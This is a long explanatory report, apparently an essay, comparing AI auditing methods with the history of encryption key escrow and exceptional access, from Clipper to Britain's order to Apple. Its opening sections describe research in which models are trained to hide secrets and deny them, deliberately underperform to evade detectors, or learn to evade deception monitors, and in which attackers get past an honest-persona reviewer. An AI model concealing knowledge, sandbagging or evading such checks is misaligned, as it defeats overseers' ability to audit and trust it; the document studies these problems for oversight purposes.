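*AuditBench* also found that no tool in its original comparison improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the models that were hardest to audit. A tool that pushes a model's internal states towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed the false leads. An audit key that makes a model more willing to confess could therefore make an audit worse.

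Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box techniques worked best. They trained models to use a secret (a word, a coded instruction or the user's gender) while denying that they knew it. A second model then tried to guess the secret with help from each technique. The most effective technique was to write the start of the first model's answer and let that model finish it. Reading the first model's internal states also helped, but less. The task was easier than a real audit because the second model was told what sort of secret to look for.

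Despite these results, an auditor may need more than a chat window. The best black-box techniques need controls that many chat products don't offer, such as writing part of the model's reply, so the auditor still depends on what the company allows. And internal access did help on the original auditing-game model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. With this tool, an automated auditor could discover the hidden motive without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Anthropic also used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. The descriptions can contain invented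 details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their conclusions with other methods.

Existing auditing methods have mostly failed to detect some kinds of concealment. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them. Shenoy and colleagues report that ten detection methods all failed to do so reliably. Their own adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two of these models, but also in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that were not underperforming. This difference is useful evidence, but far from enough to establish that a given model is underperforming on purpose.

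The honest persona is a form of deep access, so it can't make up for a developer's refusal to give auditors access. A secret phrase in the deployed weights could in principle make up for that refusal, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to plant it properly. A developer with something to hide could plant a phrase that always produces a clean report.

### Does the audit signal have to be secret?

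The main argument for secrecy is that a developer who knows how an audit works can train a model to pass it. Casper and colleagues made this point about black-box tests, where a developer who knows the questions can change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying flaw.

This can also happen by accident. Suppose an audit catches a flawed model 90% of the time, and an honest developer keeps retraining the model and repeating the audit until a version passes. If the retraining never fixes the flaw and the audit results are independent, the chance that a flawed version passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

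Building the audit signal into training may be even riskier. *Avoiding AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that simple detectors that read a model's internal states can identify 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. But training a model against such a detector can either make the model honest or teach it to evade the detector.

All of this is a good reason to keep the audit signal away from the people and programs that train the model, but not to hide how the audit works in general.

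It is also unclear how much protection secrecy gives. In the Llama replica, training against one kind of interrogation also defeated two techniques it had not targeted, though it did not defeat the honest persona. An auditor therefore can't assume that an unfamiliar question will get past a model's defences.

Dietz and colleagues tested the persona's resistance on two other models, using an automated attacker that tried to get harmful answers past the review. None of the 30 attempts aimed only at the main model got past the persona's review. Attempts aimed at the persona succeeded after four tries on average. A small change to the review instruction protected one of the models through 50 attempts but did not help the other. All these attacks came through the conversation. Dietz and colleagues did not try training a model to defeat the adapter, though a determined developer might, since the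 method is public.

An auditor could get much of the benefit of secrecy by training a new adapter after the developer has committed to a final set of weights, because the developer cannot have trained the model against that particular adapter. This need not take much data, since Dietz and colleagues made each Llama adapter with only about 2,000 to 3,000 examples. The developer could still train the model against adapters of its own, and it is an open question whether resistance to one adapter would carry over to another.

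To use this approach, the auditor must be able to fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to allow this without leaking the weights, such as a restricted interface or a secure research site. A few outside evaluators now work inside AI companies.

Secrecy also makes an audit method harder to check. *Who does the confessing* was able to expose the introspection adapter's misreporting because anyone can download the adapter. If the adapter were secret, everyone else would have to trust the key holder's account of its error rate. Auditors would do better to publish their training method and its measured error rates, and to withhold only the adapter itself and the test questions until the developer has stopped changing the model.

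## Why did the key escrow plans of the 1990s fail?

The key escrow plans of the 1990s failed mainly because few people outside the US government wanted encryption that the government could unlock, and no law made them use it. Experts also found serious security problems, some of which would affect any system that gives outsiders quick and secret access. The best-known plan used the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993.

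### How Clipper worked

The chip was a response to a telephone accessory that AT&T announced in 1992. The accessory plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base and encrypted calls to anyone who had the same device. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed the chip to replace the device's original encryption. AT&T adopted the chip, and the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices.

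When two people with Clipper devices began a secure call, the devices agreed on a new session key, which the chips used to scramble the speech in both directions. The scrambling method, Skipjack, was classified. Each chip had a permanent 80-bit unit key, and the government kept a copy of that key in two parts.

Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994), describe the arrangement from the inside. Miles Smid managed the escrow programme, and Dorothy Denning was one of its outside reviewers. A computer in a secure facility generated the unit key and two components, such that:

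unit key = component 1 XOR component 2

XOR compares two strings of binary digits and gives 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match. Because the first component was random, neither component alone revealed anything about the unit key. Cutting the key in half would have been much less safe, since a thief with one half would have had only about a trillion (2^40) possibilities to try for the other. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, held one component, and an office in the Treasury Department held the other.

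Each encrypted call came with a block of data called the law enforcement access field. It contained the session key, encrypted with the unit key, along with the chip's serial number and a check value to reveal tampering. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. A receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it received a valid field.

A wiretap would then have worked like this:

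1. The police intercept the line, and a special computer uses the family key to read the chip's serial number.
2. They send the serial number to both escrow agents and certify that they have legal authority for the wiretap. A government lawyer has to confirm this.
3. Officers from each agent bring their component to the police on a floppy disk.
4. The computer combines the components into the unit key, uses that to decrypt the session key, and uses the session key to decrypt the call.
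5. The police erase the unit key when their authority expires.

The legal authority came from existing wiretap laws. Title III of a 1968 act covered criminal investigations, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 covered intelligence, and 37 states had wiretap laws of their own. The procedures required escrow agents to release the components once they received a proper certification.

### The government's case

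The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that officials thought they had three options: do nothing and risk losing wiretaps, promote weak encryption that would leave everyone's information exposed, or promote strong encryption with escrow. Denning and Smid write that wiretaps had been essential in cases of organised crime, drug trafficking, corruption and terrorism.

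Officials accepted that careful criminals would avoid escrowed devices. They were more worried about careless ones, who tend to use whatever is in the shops. If escrowed devices became the standard product, many criminals would buy them without thinking about the escrow.

Supporters of Clipper could also point out that most telephone calls had no encryption at all, so a Clipper device would protect its owner against everyone except officials with the key. It might also make illegal wiretaps harder. A corrupt police officer could tap an ordinary line without telling anyone, but to listen to a Clipper call, the officer had to make a request that two agencies would record.

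Split custody came with many other precautions. Each safe took two people to open, the disks travelled in tamper-evident packages, and the staff who programmed the chips could not act as escrow agents. Denning and Smid describe these precautions in detail but say they do not assess how well the safeguards would work.

The safeguards had some obvious gaps. The two agents were not independent, because both belonged to the executive branch and ultimately answered to the president. If each had an independent 1% chance of improperly releasing its component in a given year, the chance of both doing so would be 0.01%, but with a shared superior it could be higher. The National Research Council noted that earlier White House staff had tried to use the tax authority against political enemies. The Treasury could also conduct some wiretaps, and the Justice Department was responsible for auditing the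 system it sponsored.

The escrow procedures also set no specific penalty for violations and stated that a violation was not grounds for excluding evidence in court. Erasing a released key mattered because it could decrypt every call to or from that device for the life of the chip. The government planned to automate the erasure, but the working system still lacked this feature in early 1996. Even with the key split, there was no way to prove that nobody had kept a complete copy when the chip was made.

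### The flaw that Blaze found

The NSA gave Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, a sample of a related card for encrypting computer data and agreed that he could publish what he found. In 1994, he discovered that the check value in the access field was too short. A user could keep the strong encryption and escape the escrow by sending a bogus field that the receiving device accepted but the police could not use.

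Estimates of the time needed to produce a bogus field ranged from 28 to 42 minutes, which was too long for a telephone call but not for email. Denning and Smid replied that the finished cards would include a countermeasure.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* (June 1994) correctly noted that nobody could use the flaw to read other people's messages, and that anyone who wanted to avoid escrow had simpler options, such as a different encryption device. But a different device works only if the other person has one too. Blaze's technique worked with ordinary escrowed equipment at the other end, which the check value should have prevented.

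The government had classified Skipjack and the details of the access field so that nobody could build compatible devices without escrow. To reassure the public, it invited outside experts to examine Skipjack, and they found no significant risk of a hidden weakness in the cipher. The flaw was in the access field, and Blaze found it without classified information by experimenting with the card through its normal interface. Secrecy had made the design harder for outsiders to review, but it did not protect the mechanism from someone who had a card and time to test it.

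According to NIST, government researchers already knew that a determined user could defeat the access feature, and had accepted this as a trade-off. Even if that is true, it is hardly reassuring about secret designs, because officials had decided which weaknesses were acceptable in a system the public was supposed to trust, and outsiders could not review the decision. A much older rule in cryptography, which the National Research Council traces to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

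### What the experts concluded

The National Research Council's report came from a 16-member committee, 13 of whom had security clearances. Those 13 concluded that the public could debate encryption policy adequately without the classified details. The full committee recommended that the government try escrow on its own communications before promoting it to everyone else.

A National Research Council committee gave four reasons for waiting on key escrow. Nobody had run escrow on a large scale, and the people with the most to hide could easily avoid it. Imposing one solution might also hold back new products. The most important reason was that nobody knew whether customers would want escrow, or in what form. The committee did see benefits, including for businesses that lose the keys to their own files, so it leaned towards delaying escrow rather than rejecting it.

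Eleven cryptographers and computer security experts, including Blaze, were more pessimistic. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), they considered any system that would meet the government's demands, whatever its design. The government wanted access without the user's knowledge, adoption almost everywhere, and keys within two hours, day or night.

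Critics of key escrow warned that insiders might misuse keys out of greed or ideology, or under blackmail. A whole agency could also misuse them, for example by spying on foreign companies to help domestic ones. Users are normally the first to notice that something is wrong, but they could not notice this misuse because the system had to hide each release of a key from them.

Outsiders might steal the keys, since a key holder's database would be worth far more to a thief than any one person's key. Using many small key holders makes each a less tempting target, but the National Research Council observed that it also leaves each with less money for security.

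Key escrow would have operated on such a large scale that even a low error rate would have led to wrongful releases of keys. The United States had over 17,000 law enforcement agencies, and the 1997 group expected hundreds of billions of session keys. For each request, a key holder would have had two hours to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the permitted dates. If each agency made ten requests a year and key holders wrongly approved one request in 10,000, there would be 17 wrongful releases a year in the United States alone.

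Abelson and colleagues thought that a global key escrow system could cost many billions of dollars, and that splitting each key between two holders would at least double the holders' costs.

### Which problems were permanent?

The 1997 report attributes these difficulties to the government's demands rather than to any particular design. This is convincing for some of them. Any escrow system creates a second way to reach the data, which somebody has to guard. People with authorised access can abuse it, however good the technology is. Criminals can choose a product without escrow, unless the government bans such products and can enforce the ban.

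Escrow also conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each session key after use so that a later theft cannot expose earlier conversations. With Clipper, an eavesdropper could record encrypted calls for years and decrypt them all after obtaining one unit key.

Other findings concerned the technology of the time. The 1997 group wrote that building a secure system on this scale was far beyond the "current competency of the field", which leaves open whether engineers could build one later. The cost of special chips, the couriers with floppy disks and the lack of operating experience were also features of the 1990s.

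Even the permanent problems show only that escrow adds some risk, not how much or whether the benefits are worth it. The second edition of *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) left that judgement to policymakers and the market. It also acknowledged that small key recovery systems are not hard to build, and that many organisations already had ways to keep their own data available. A company can keep a spare key in a bank's safe deposit box, for example, but this doesn't work for a government that wants the key within two hours and without the owner's knowledge.

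### Why the government gave up

Almost everyone who sent official comments on the Clipper standard condemned it, but the government adopted it anyway in February 1994. Use was voluntary, even for federal agencies. According to Blaze, AT&T was the only company to produce a full product based on the system. By early 1996, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 devices in that product line, and only some of them contained the chip. The Clipper-only version went mostly to US government customers.

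Price was part of the problem. AT&T's Clipper device cost over $1,000. The chip cost only about $10 in bulk, but software could encrypt data for almost nothing, and software companies did not want their customers to need extra hardware.

The government's main leverage over these companies was export control. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. In 1995, the government offered to relax the rules for software with keys of up to 64 bits (the usual limit was 40) if an approved escrow agent held the keys. This was not very attractive to companies with customers overseas, because a foreign business worried about American spying would have little reason to buy a product whose keys the US government could obtain, especially if a local competitor sold one without escrow.

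Escrow therefore needed other governments to cooperate, but their support was limited. The United States held talks through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Under the resulting guidelines, as reproduced by the web standards body W3C, national policies "may allow" lawful access to keys or decrypted data, so countries were free not to allow it.

Officials and companies kept trying under the new name "key recovery". By mid-1998, according to Abelson and colleagues, nobody had produced a design that met both the government's demands and users' requirements for security and cost. The government abandoned the effort in 2000. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) attributes this to pressure from industry during the dotcom boom and resistance from certain US allies. The government also relaxed its export rules, so companies could sell strong encryption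 to the mass market abroad without a special licence.

Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government, but it can't explain the whole failure, because the later plans did not depend on Clipper's access field. Blaze himself thinks escrow would probably have failed even if the mechanism had been sound.

### The FBI's forecast

In 1992, an FBI unit predicted that within three years no more than 40% of Title III wiretaps would be intelligible, and in the worst case none would be. Abelson and colleagues, who report the forecast, say that police surveillance instead became much more effective over the next two decades.

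Blaze cites official figures showing that police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. If 60% of those wiretaps had been unintelligible, the number would have been about 1,900. Blaze attributes this to investigators adapting. Encryption protects a message as it travels between two computers, but the readable text or the key is usually available on one of them, and the police can often get it there.

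The forecast was clearly wrong about the timing, but the figures are weaker evidence that the FBI had nothing to fear. They don't count wiretaps that the police never requested because they expected to hear only noise. Strong encryption of telephone calls was also still uncommon in 2010. And the government won narrower access requirements for regulated telephone networks, which probably helped keep wiretaps working.

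## How has the argument over exceptional access gone since 2015?

The argument has become more specific since 2015, but neither side has won. Supporters of exceptional access moved from general appeals to designs, and critics found serious problems in the best-known ones. Britain gave Apple a legal order aimed at the encryption of customers' stored data and refused to admit the order existed until a tribunal confirmed it in November 2026. The European Union has asked a group of experts to look for a technical solution.

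The dispute resumed because encryption had become an ordinary feature of phones and messaging apps. From 2014, Apple designed iPhones so that it could no longer extract a customer's data for the police. Many apps also adopted end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient have the keys, so the company running the app has no readable messages to hand over.

### The case for a front door

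In a statement that Abelson and colleagues quote in *Keys under doormats* (2015), James Comey, then director of the FBI, said he wanted to "use the front door, with clarity and transparency", rather than a back door. By the front door he meant court orders under published law. He also argued that attackers will exploit any weakness they find, so it is safer to build access in at the design stage than to improvise it when police arrive with a warrant.

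After the Charlie Hebdo murders in Paris, David Cameron, then the British prime minister, argued that the country should not allow a means of communication that the government could not read even with a warrant signed by the home secretary.

Comey's engineering argument is reasonable but limited. A mechanism that outsiders have reviewed is probably safer than one a company writes in a hurry, but for most users the relevant comparison is between a planned mechanism and none. The term "front door" describes the legal authority for access, not the technology, and does not specify who keeps the key, how quickly they must produce it, or what happens if somebody steals it.

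### What *Keys under doormats* objected to

Abelson and 14 colleagues, including many of the experts behind the 1997 report on key escrow, complained that the police had offered nothing closer to a specification than Comey's statement. So they examined the most obvious way to add escrow to a messaging app.

An encrypted message usually consists of the text, scrambled with a fresh key k, and a copy of k, scrambled with the recipient's public key. Anyone can use a public key to scramble something, but only the holder of the matching private key can unscramble it. To add escrow, the app scrambles k a second time, so that each message contains:

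- the text, encrypted with k
- k, encrypted with the recipient's public key
- k, encrypted with the escrow agent's public key

The police can then intercept the message and ask the escrow agent to recover k.

Like Clipper, this design gives up forward secrecy, so one stolen key can expose old messages. Suppose an intruder has recorded three years of a service's traffic and then spends 30 days inside its systems undetected. Forward secrecy would limit the intruder to at most those 30 days of messages, but a stolen escrow key that the service had used throughout would expose all three years. The service could replace the escrow key every month and destroy the old ones, but then the police could not read old messages either. To let the police look back over a year of messages, the service would have to keep keys that an intruder could steal and use to read the same messages.

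Modern apps also tend to use one key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An escrow agent with that key could forge messages as well as read them, so defendants could challenge the evidence. Using separate keys would avoid this, but it would double the computation and create more opportunities for mistakes.

The second general objection was complexity. Exceptional access across the internet would involve hundreds of thousands of developers, and each new feature can interact with others in ways that create security flaws. An access feature is especially hard to test because the police would normally use it in secret, so few people would notice a flaw.

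The third objection was that the keys would attract thieves. Security engineers normally protect valuable keys by storing them offline or splitting them among several holders. Abelson and colleagues argued that police would need the keys too quickly for either precaution to be practical. Intruders had already broken into telephone wiretapping systems that had built-in access.

These objections are not equally strong. The one about split keys depends on how quickly the police demand access, and would largely disappear if they could wait several days. A law that covered only a few large companies would involve far fewer developers. The loss of forward secrecy is harder to avoid for messages, but it matters much less for a locked phone, which has to keep its contents readable to its owner anyway.

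Abelson and colleagues thought the greatest obstacle might be jurisdiction. If a British company's messaging app has users in China, the Chinese police could demand the same access as the British police. As in the 1990s, foreign buyers would have reason to avoid products that the US government could unlock. Phones could carry a different key for each country of sale, but this would not help investigators unlock a traveller's phone, which may be the one they want.

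Each additional key holder also makes a theft more likely. If 50 countries each held a key and each had an independent 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Separate national keys would limit the damage from each theft, but engineering can't settle which governments deserve a key.

### Apple and the FBI

The best-known test came a few months later and did not involve escrow. In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that one of them had used for his county job, but it was locked with a four-digit passcode and would erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

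In February 2016, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple had no key to hand over, so the order required it to write software that would turn off the phone's automatic erasure, let the FBI enter guesses electronically and remove any deliberate delay between guesses. Trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would then have taken about 13 minutes, at the 80 milliseconds per guess that Abelson and colleagues give for the iPhone's hardware limit.

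The FBI had a strong case on the facts. The phone belonged to the county, its user was dead, and the FBI was investigating a mass killing. The order allowed Apple to tie the software to this one phone, and the Justice Department said Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it afterwards.

Apple objected mainly to the precedent. Even if each copy of the software worked on only one phone, a court that could order Apple to write it once could do so again. Apple received or contested at least 11 orders from US federal courts in 2015 and 2016, although most concerned older phones that it could already read. Apple also argued that forcing it to write code was compelled speech.

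No court settled the matter. The day before a hearing in March 2016, the government asked for a delay, and a week later the FBI announced that it had unlocked the phone with a third party's help. Comey later indicated that the tool had cost more than $1.3 million. In a separate case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge had already refused to make Apple unlock a phone, ruling that a 1789 law did not give the government such broad power.

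The outcome was awkward for the FBI, which had told a court that it needed Apple's help and then got into the phone without it, and for Apple, whose phone turned out to be less secure than its owner might have expected. By 2020, at least 2,000 US law enforcement agencies had tools for getting into locked phones. Such tools avoid the need for a built-in mechanism, but they work only until the phone's maker fixes the flaw they rely on, and criminals may find the same flaw.

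### Ozzie's phone vault

Several proposals in 2018 tried to answer the complaint that supporters never offered a design. One of the most detailed came from Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft. His system, called Clear, was for locked phones only:

1. The phone's maker creates a pair of keys, puts the public key in every phone and keeps the private key in a guarded vault.
2. Each phone encrypts its own passcode with the public key and stores the result.
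3. Police who have seized a phone and obtained a warrant make the phone display the encrypted passcode, which they send to the maker.
4. The maker checks the request, decrypts the passcode in the vault and sends it back.
5. When the police use it, the phone permanently freezes its contents, so that nobody can alter them or use the phone normally again.

Ozzie's proposal answers much of the criticism in *Keys under doormats*. The police need the phone itself, so they can't use the system to read millions of people's messages from a distance. They can also wait to unlock a seized phone, which makes it more practical to keep the keys in an offline vault. And because access ruins the phone, the police can't search it secretly and then return it. Ozzie pointed out that phone makers already guard the keys they use to approve software updates, and that the theft of those keys would also be a disaster.

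Critics replied that the comparison with update keys was misleading. A maker approves updates only occasionally and can limit the job to a few trusted people, but it might have to unlock phones for thousands of police forces every day. More frequent use means more staff, more forged requests and more opportunities for theft.

The cryptographer Eran Tromer also found a way to trick the system. A thief steals a phone, copies its encrypted passcode onto a decoy and arranges for the police to seize the decoy. The maker decrypts the passcode in good faith. When the police type it into the decoy, the decoy transmits it to the thief, who can then unlock the stolen phone. A designer could try to prevent this by making each phone prove its identity, but that would require additional secure hardware, which could have its own flaws. The trick supports the warning about complexity because the thief succeeds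 even though every step of the official procedure works as intended, but it doesn't prove that every design will fail.

### GCHQ's extra participant

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published six principles for exceptional access in November 2018. They accepted that governments should seek access only with a legitimate need and legal authority, and that investigators would have to adapt to new technology and should not expect to succeed every time. They also called for transparency, and for targeted access that would not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users.

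Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, recalls two of their other claims, that the details of any scheme would probably become public anyway and that criminals would not simply switch services when they found out. If both are right, keeping a scheme's existence secret achieves little.

Levy and Robinson also suggested how access to messages might work. In many apps, the company's server sends each phone a list of the people in a conversation, and the phone encrypts every message for each of them. The company could add a police officer to the list and stop the app from announcing the addition. Critics called this the "ghost" proposal.

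It has advantages over escrow. There is no master key to steal, the cipher stays the same, and the officer sees only messages sent after joining. An intruder who broke in later could not read years of old conversations.

Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp were among 47 organisations and experts who objected to the proposal in an open letter in 2019. They argued that encryption is of little use if people can't be sure who can read their messages, and that the proposal would have companies deceive their users about this. Companies would also have to change their apps to hide the extra participant, which would put the ability to hide people on every user's phone, even if the police used it against only a few suspects. This is a strong reply because it suggests that the design conflicts with the officials' own principle about trust between companies and users.

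### Attempts at a common framework

Other groups tried to improve the argument without choosing a design. In 2018, the US National Academies published *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*. Its committee made no recommendation for or against exceptional access, but listed eight questions to ask about any proposal. The first is whether the proposal would give investigators access at the scale and speed they want. The others are how it would affect security, human rights and business, who would pay, whether anyone could oversee the system effectively, how it would fit with existing law, and how other countries would respond.

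The framework makes it harder for either side to discuss only the considerations that favour it. But it doesn't assign weights to the answers, so two people could agree on all eight and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, made a little more progress in 2019. Its members included Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, and Susan Landau, who helped write *Keys under doormats*. The group rejected two extreme positions: that people should stop looking for ways to provide access to encrypted information, and that the police cannot protect the public without access to all of it.

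The group thought that locked phones in police custody, not messages in transit, were the most promising subject for further discussion. Both sides made significant concessions. Security experts agreed to keep discussing built-in access to phones, and former officials agreed to set aside the messages that police chiefs and ministers had talked about most. The group did not endorse any particular design, and it wanted any future design to meet conditions such as being auditable and opening only one phone per use.

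### Britain's order to Apple

The next major fight was over data stored on Apple's iCloud service. Apple normally holds the keys to much of this data and can hand the data over to the police. Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature, keeps the keys on the user's devices instead, so Apple can't read the protected data even when it receives a lawful request.

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The Washington Post published the first report of a notice to Apple on 7 February 2025, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). Later that month, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users. Martin writes that this appears to have been Apple's way of complying. According to *UK secrecy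 over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), users elsewhere could still turn the feature on as of 21 November 2026.

The government says it asked for nothing unusual. A spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators, as it had for years, and that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcels or car. The government has a point, because Apple did not have to invent a new kind of access to withdraw the feature. It went back to holding keys it had held before. But the withdrawal affected every British customer who wanted the extra protection, and anyone who steals those keys from Apple, or tricks it into using them, can gain access too.

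The case also bore out the warning about jurisdiction, though the conflict was with an ally rather than China. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. She said the demand would have allowed access to Americans' encrypted data, which implies that it reached beyond British users. In October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026).

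### The ruling on secrecy

Apple challenged the government before a British tribunal that hears certain national security cases. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals then brought their own claim. Apple's first claim ended because circumstances changed, and Apple began a second in July 2026.

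The government still would neither confirm nor deny that it had given Apple a notice. On 19 November 2026, the tribunal ruled that the government had failed to show that confirming this would damage national security, and stated publicly that Apple had received one. Crane (2026) summarises the reasoning in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*. The tribunal inferred that the government had authorised official press briefings, and the government had also allowed Apple to brief US officials. By then, anyone with a passing interest in the subject knew about the notice.

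The government offered little evidence. Administrative Court Blog notes that the home secretary said an investigation into the press reports had identified no government source, but gave no details of the investigation. She also provided no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done harm. This mattered because the tribunal must usually accept a home secretary's judgement about national security unless it is irrational or legally flawed.

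The ruling is narrow because it depends heavily on how much had already leaked. A government that kept a similar notice out of the newspapers might still be able to hide it. The notice's contents remain unpublished, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

It is unclear how much of that hearing will be public. In September 2026, the tribunal excluded the campaign groups from part of the argument, and both the groups and Apple from another part. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal spoke for the interests of those excluded. This is better than no representation, but Apple can't correct a technical mistake in evidence it never sees.

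### Europe's missing roadmap

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has started by looking for a suitable technology. In April 2025, it announced a Technology Roadmap on encryption, meant to identify ways for the police to read encrypted data lawfully while safeguarding cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The roadmap followed a report by a group of officials and experts that EU governments set up in 2023 to study police access to data.

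CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, found that group's report well argued from the police point of view but lacking concrete solutions. It thought the officials were hoping for one simple fix. Abelson and colleagues had made much the same complaint about the FBI ten years earlier.

The European Commission's *Informal Commission Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption* describes a group of up to 15 members that identifies technical options, assesses whether each would help the police and maintain security, and makes recommendations. Three of the places go to the EU's cybersecurity agency, its police agency and its data protection supervisor. The group has to consider attacks by hostile states, and the options must allow access to specific people's data, with adequate oversight and remedies for those affected. "Lawful access" in this document also covers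 forensic tools and remote data collection, so the experts could recommend better ways into individual devices without recommending a built-in mechanism.

The timetable for the European Commission's technology roadmap on encryption appears to have slipped. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* gave the second quarter of 2026 as the completion date. The expert group's own deadline was 12 months after its creation, but RIPE's *European Commission informal Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption* shows that applications to join stayed open until 1 September 2025. On 12 June 2026, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Encryption and concerns about access to private online communication* (2026) described the Commission as still preparing the roadmap, and the Commission does not appear to have published it since.

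According to Inside Privacy, the Commission did not indicate that it would propose a law requiring companies to break encryption. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that, in separate talks on a law against child sexual abuse, EU negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content. For now, the EU seems further from requiring exceptional access than Britain is.

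Public opinion gives the Commission some reason for caution. In a November 2025 survey of 26,453 people across the EU, which included questions from the Agency for Fundamental Rights, 77% called encryption of their private messages very or fairly important. While 62% worried about criminals reading their messages, only 37% worried about the police, and that share ranged from 11% in Sweden to 58% in Poland. These figures don't show how many people oppose exceptional access, because the question was about access without the person's knowledge or permission and did not mention a warrant or a serious crime.

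### Where the two sides stand

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Abelson and colleagues did not object to lawful surveillance that respects human rights, and the European Commission calls strong encryption necessary for cybersecurity and privacy. Comey, the GCHQ officials and the Carnegie group all wanted clear legal authority and some transparency. Few participants on either side defend letting one government read everyone's messages at will.

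The two sides still disagree about whether access can be safe enough. The digital rights group EFF holds that no technical form of lawful access to end-to-end encrypted messages preserves security and privacy. It and more than 80 other organisations, companies and experts signed CDT's *Joint Letter European Internal Security Strategy* (2025), which urges the European Commission to change course. The Commission's instructions assume that there might be a solution that does not undermine cybersecurity. If not undermining cybersecurity means adding no risk, every built-in mechanism fails, because each one gives attackers another target. If it means adding only an acceptable risk, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, and cryptographers have no special authority on that question.

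The argument is also about who has to prove their case. Abelson and colleagues wanted governments to publish concrete technical requirements, so that outsiders could look for weaknesses before any law passed. Britain reversed that order with Apple by issuing its notice first, and the terms are still secret.

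## What happened when built-in access fell into the wrong hands?

Unauthorized people have taken over built-in access at least twice. Somebody used a Greek telephone network's wiretapping function to bug the prime minister, and hackers altered Juniper firewalls in a way that could let them read customers' encrypted traffic. Hackers have also broken into US telephone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders, and US officials say that hackers reached a Google database of surveillance targets. In the case of the Swiss company Crypto AG, by contrast, the intended holders kept their secret access for decades, and the company's customers were deceived.

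| Case | What the access was | Intended holder | Who used it | How long | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece | Software that copies calls | Police with a warrant | Unknown | About 7 months | A faulty update blocked text messages |
| Google | Database of surveillance orders | Google staff | Hackers, reportedly Chinese | Not public | Google announced a breach in 2010; officials described the database in 2013 |
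| Juniper | Predictable random numbers | Unknown, perhaps the NSA | Hackers, reportedly Chinese, had the means | Over 3 years | A code review |
| Salt Typhoon | Wiretap systems and records | Phone companies and police | Hackers linked to China | Not public | Press reports in 2024 |
| Crypto AG | Weakened ciphers | US and German intelligence | The same agencies | About 5 decades | Leaked internal histories |

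### The Athens wiretaps

Ericsson, the Swedish company that made Vodafone's telephone exchanges, supplied two programs for wiretaps. One ran in the exchange and copied calls to a police line. Phone company staff used the other, a management program, to enter each tap after seeing a warrant. Each program kept its own list of taps, so an auditor could compare the two lists and look for taps that nobody had requested.

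Vodafone Greece had not bought the optional program for managing wiretaps. But Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* that a routine upgrade in early 2003 installed the call-copying software on Vodafone's exchanges anyway. The company could then tap calls but lacked the usual means of controlling that ability.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, someone installed hidden software on three exchanges. It started the copying function directly and sent the calls of about 100 people to 14 mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, several ministers, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. The software kept its list of tapped numbers in a private area of memory and apparently left itself out when technicians listed the running programs. It also had a backdoor, triggered by an ordinary command with a particular ending, that switched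 off the log and let the intruders control the taps.

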